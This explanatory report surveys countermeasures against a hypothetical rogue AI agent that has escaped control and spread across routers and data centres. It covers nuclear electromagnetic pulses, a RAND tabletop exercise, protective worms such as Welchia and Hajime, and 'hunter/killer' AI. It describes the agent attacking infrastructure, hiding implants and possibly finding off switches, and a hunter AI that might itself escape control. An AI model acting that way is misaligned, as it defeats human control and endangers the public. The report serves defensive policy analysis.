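The fast first part of the pulse creates a voltage in wires and other conductors. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, possibly enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more, so a router connected to a long cable would be at greater risk than one without.

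Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the 500 volts to about 50. Brick and concrete protect less, but still significantly. Modern electronics also often have some protection against static electricity, and Vermeer argues that the only way to know how many devices would fail is to set off a pulse. The large computing centres that might be the main targets may be among the better-shielded buildings.

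A single explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. At that strength, covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere has to recover after each one.

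Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulse could also wreck electricity grids and communications that people would need to survive and to fight the agent. If the agent had shielded machines or backups, it might recover before people did. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, particularly on a global scale. It looks even less viable against an agent on small devices, because even one shielded device with a full copy could let it return.

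### What officials found they lacked

RAND also ran an exercise on this kind of crisis with people who might have to manage one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard about a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

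At first, participants couldn't tell who had attacked them. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, possibly around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help locking down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so choosing the wrong one could have been disastrous. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

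They also didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, how to disable only the riskiest machines or how much a shutdown would harm the public. Private companies make and operate many of these machines, some of them abroad, and the government had no adequate way to coordinate with those companies at short notice. Participants wanted shutdown plans, secure communications and backup systems for food, finance and health care.

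Every group wanted to counterattack once it knew that AI agents were responsible, but none knew how best to do it. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials needed to organise a response.

Some participants thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. This disagreement would matter in a clean-up of household devices, since often only the owner can unplug them. Two groups discussed public messaging, and neither reached agreement among its members on what to ask people to do.

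Smith and colleagues recorded what participants wanted, so the exercises can't show whether any of it would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. The exercises, the RAND options paper and Gruetzemacher's framework also come from a small group of researchers. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their agreement that governments are unprepared is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

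### Worms that clean other machines

Self-spreading software could reach devices whose owners never respond to a warning. Several programmers have released worms apparently meant to protect the machines they infected.

The Welchia worm, also called Nachi, appeared in August 2003. It entered Windows PCs through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, then removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix and restarted the machine. It fixed many PCs, but its search for new ones produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including those of the US Navy and Air Canada. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004, too late to prevent these disruptions.

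Wifatch did similar work on home routers and other small devices about ten years later. It removed competing malware, closed a remote login service that attackers used, and left a message advising owners to change their passwords and update the firmware. Its developers published the source code and explained their aims, but they had kept a way to send commands to other people's devices.

Hajime began spreading in October 2016 and competed with Mirai. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* says Hajime built on Mirai's password-guessing code and used ten weaknesses in all. It blocked some of the routes that Mirai used and displayed a message from its author, "Just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker with good intentions. A news report reproduced in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a paper about a language model, said Hajime was on tens of thousands of devices.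 It also quoted a warning that the author could turn them into a "massive" attack network if the author's intentions changed.

No one is publicly known to have released a worm against an AI agent. But the Hajime worm was still infecting devices when researchers measured it years later, after any emergency that might have justified it had passed. Defenders who released a worm against an AI agent might likewise have to eradicate their own worm afterwards.

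In *AntibIoTic* (2017), De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues compared Wifatch and Hajime with BrickerBot, malware that disabled insecure devices. Wifatch and Hajime protected a device only until it restarted. BrickerBot's effects could last, but only because it destroyed devices it couldn't secure.

AntibIoTic was a proposed worm that would make lasting repairs. It would break into a vulnerable device, remove other malware and warn the owner. If the owner did nothing, it would change the password or install newer firmware. It could alter the device's start-up settings to survive a restart, or a central server could reinfect the device afterward.

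This design would solve some of the earlier worms' problems but create others. An owner who missed the message might not know the new password, and many devices have no newer firmware to install. The central server would also be an obvious target for a rogue agent, since whoever controlled it could send software to every protected device.

De Donno and colleagues acknowledged that breaking into devices without the owners' consent was illegal in several countries, even with good intentions. They hoped that publishing the code would build public trust, but trust would not give them permission. Police relied on warrants or other legal powers to clean up botnets, while the people who wrote these worms had none. A warrant might authorise a similar worm, but a program that chooses its own targets could easily spread beyond the court's jurisdiction.

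*Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) used epidemic models to test how well a protective worm might compete with a botnet. When any device could reach any other, the protective worm effectively eliminated the botnet under a wide range of assumptions. In a network where a few devices had most of the connections, more than 20% of devices stayed infected in some cases. Giving owners more time to secure their own devices would respect their rights better, but it would also let the botnet grow, so the worm couldn't wait long. The models left out direct interaction between the two worms, such as one removing the other, which would be central to a contest with an adaptive agent.

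### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that governments might release against a rogue agent. "Hunter/killer" AI would break into machines running the agent and remove it. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and take up computing power, leaving less for the agent.

Unlike earlier worms, a hunter-killer could in principle recognise an implant that the agent had rewritten, work out what kind of device it was on and choose a suitable remedy. Governments could also run it in entire data centres, while the agent would have to gather computing power from hijacked machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might be enough to offset the restrictions people would need to place on the hunter-killer.

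One requirement for the hunter, advanced hacking skill, looks more realistic than it did when Vermeer wrote in November 2025, because GPT-6.2 Astra has since shown it on the Zero Energy test network. But removing another AI would also involve finding every copy and leaving the owner's machine in working order while an opponent interfered, and no public test has measured that.

The greatest fear is that the hunter would also escape control. To compete with an unrestricted opponent, it might need similar freedom to spread and make its own decisions, which Vermeer suspects may be incompatible with human control. Gruetzemacher likewise expects an effective hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as the agent. If the hunter failed, governments could have two rogue systems to remove. An off switch would help, but Vermeer warns that, in the case of digital vermin, the agent might find and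 use it.

Digital vermin would also do little against footholds. An implant that only waits for instructions uses almost no computing power, so a busy processor would hardly affect it. The vermin could do more on a GPU machine running the agent's model, but they would also deprive the owner of its use.

An AI sent to remove a rogue agent from routers and cameras would face the same physical limits as the agent and other defenders. Its model would have to run on other hardware, and it couldn't repair code that can't be rewritten.

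Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about when to use AI tools against a rogue agent. Vermeer suggests releasing the tools first and then restricting the internet to limit the agent's spread. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful after containment, because they can't immediately cut off the agent's computing or power. On household devices, Gruetzemacher's order would be difficult because the tools would need the internet connection that the authorities had just shut down. The authorities would have to leave some routes open, and the agent might use those too.

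It is also unclear how drastic this would be. Gruetzemacher's summary puts countermeasure AI in Class 0, but a footnote puts Vermeer's proposals in Class 1. Class 1 seems more appropriate for software that would break into devices in millions of homes.

Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls it highly speculative. A narrower version might be practical sooner. An internet provider could use AI to inspect and repair the routers it already manages, under its existing agreements with customers. The AI wouldn't have to break in or copy itself, and the provider could test each repair on its own equipment first. The AI would not reach most cameras and TV boxes, but it could repair the router that connects them to the internet.
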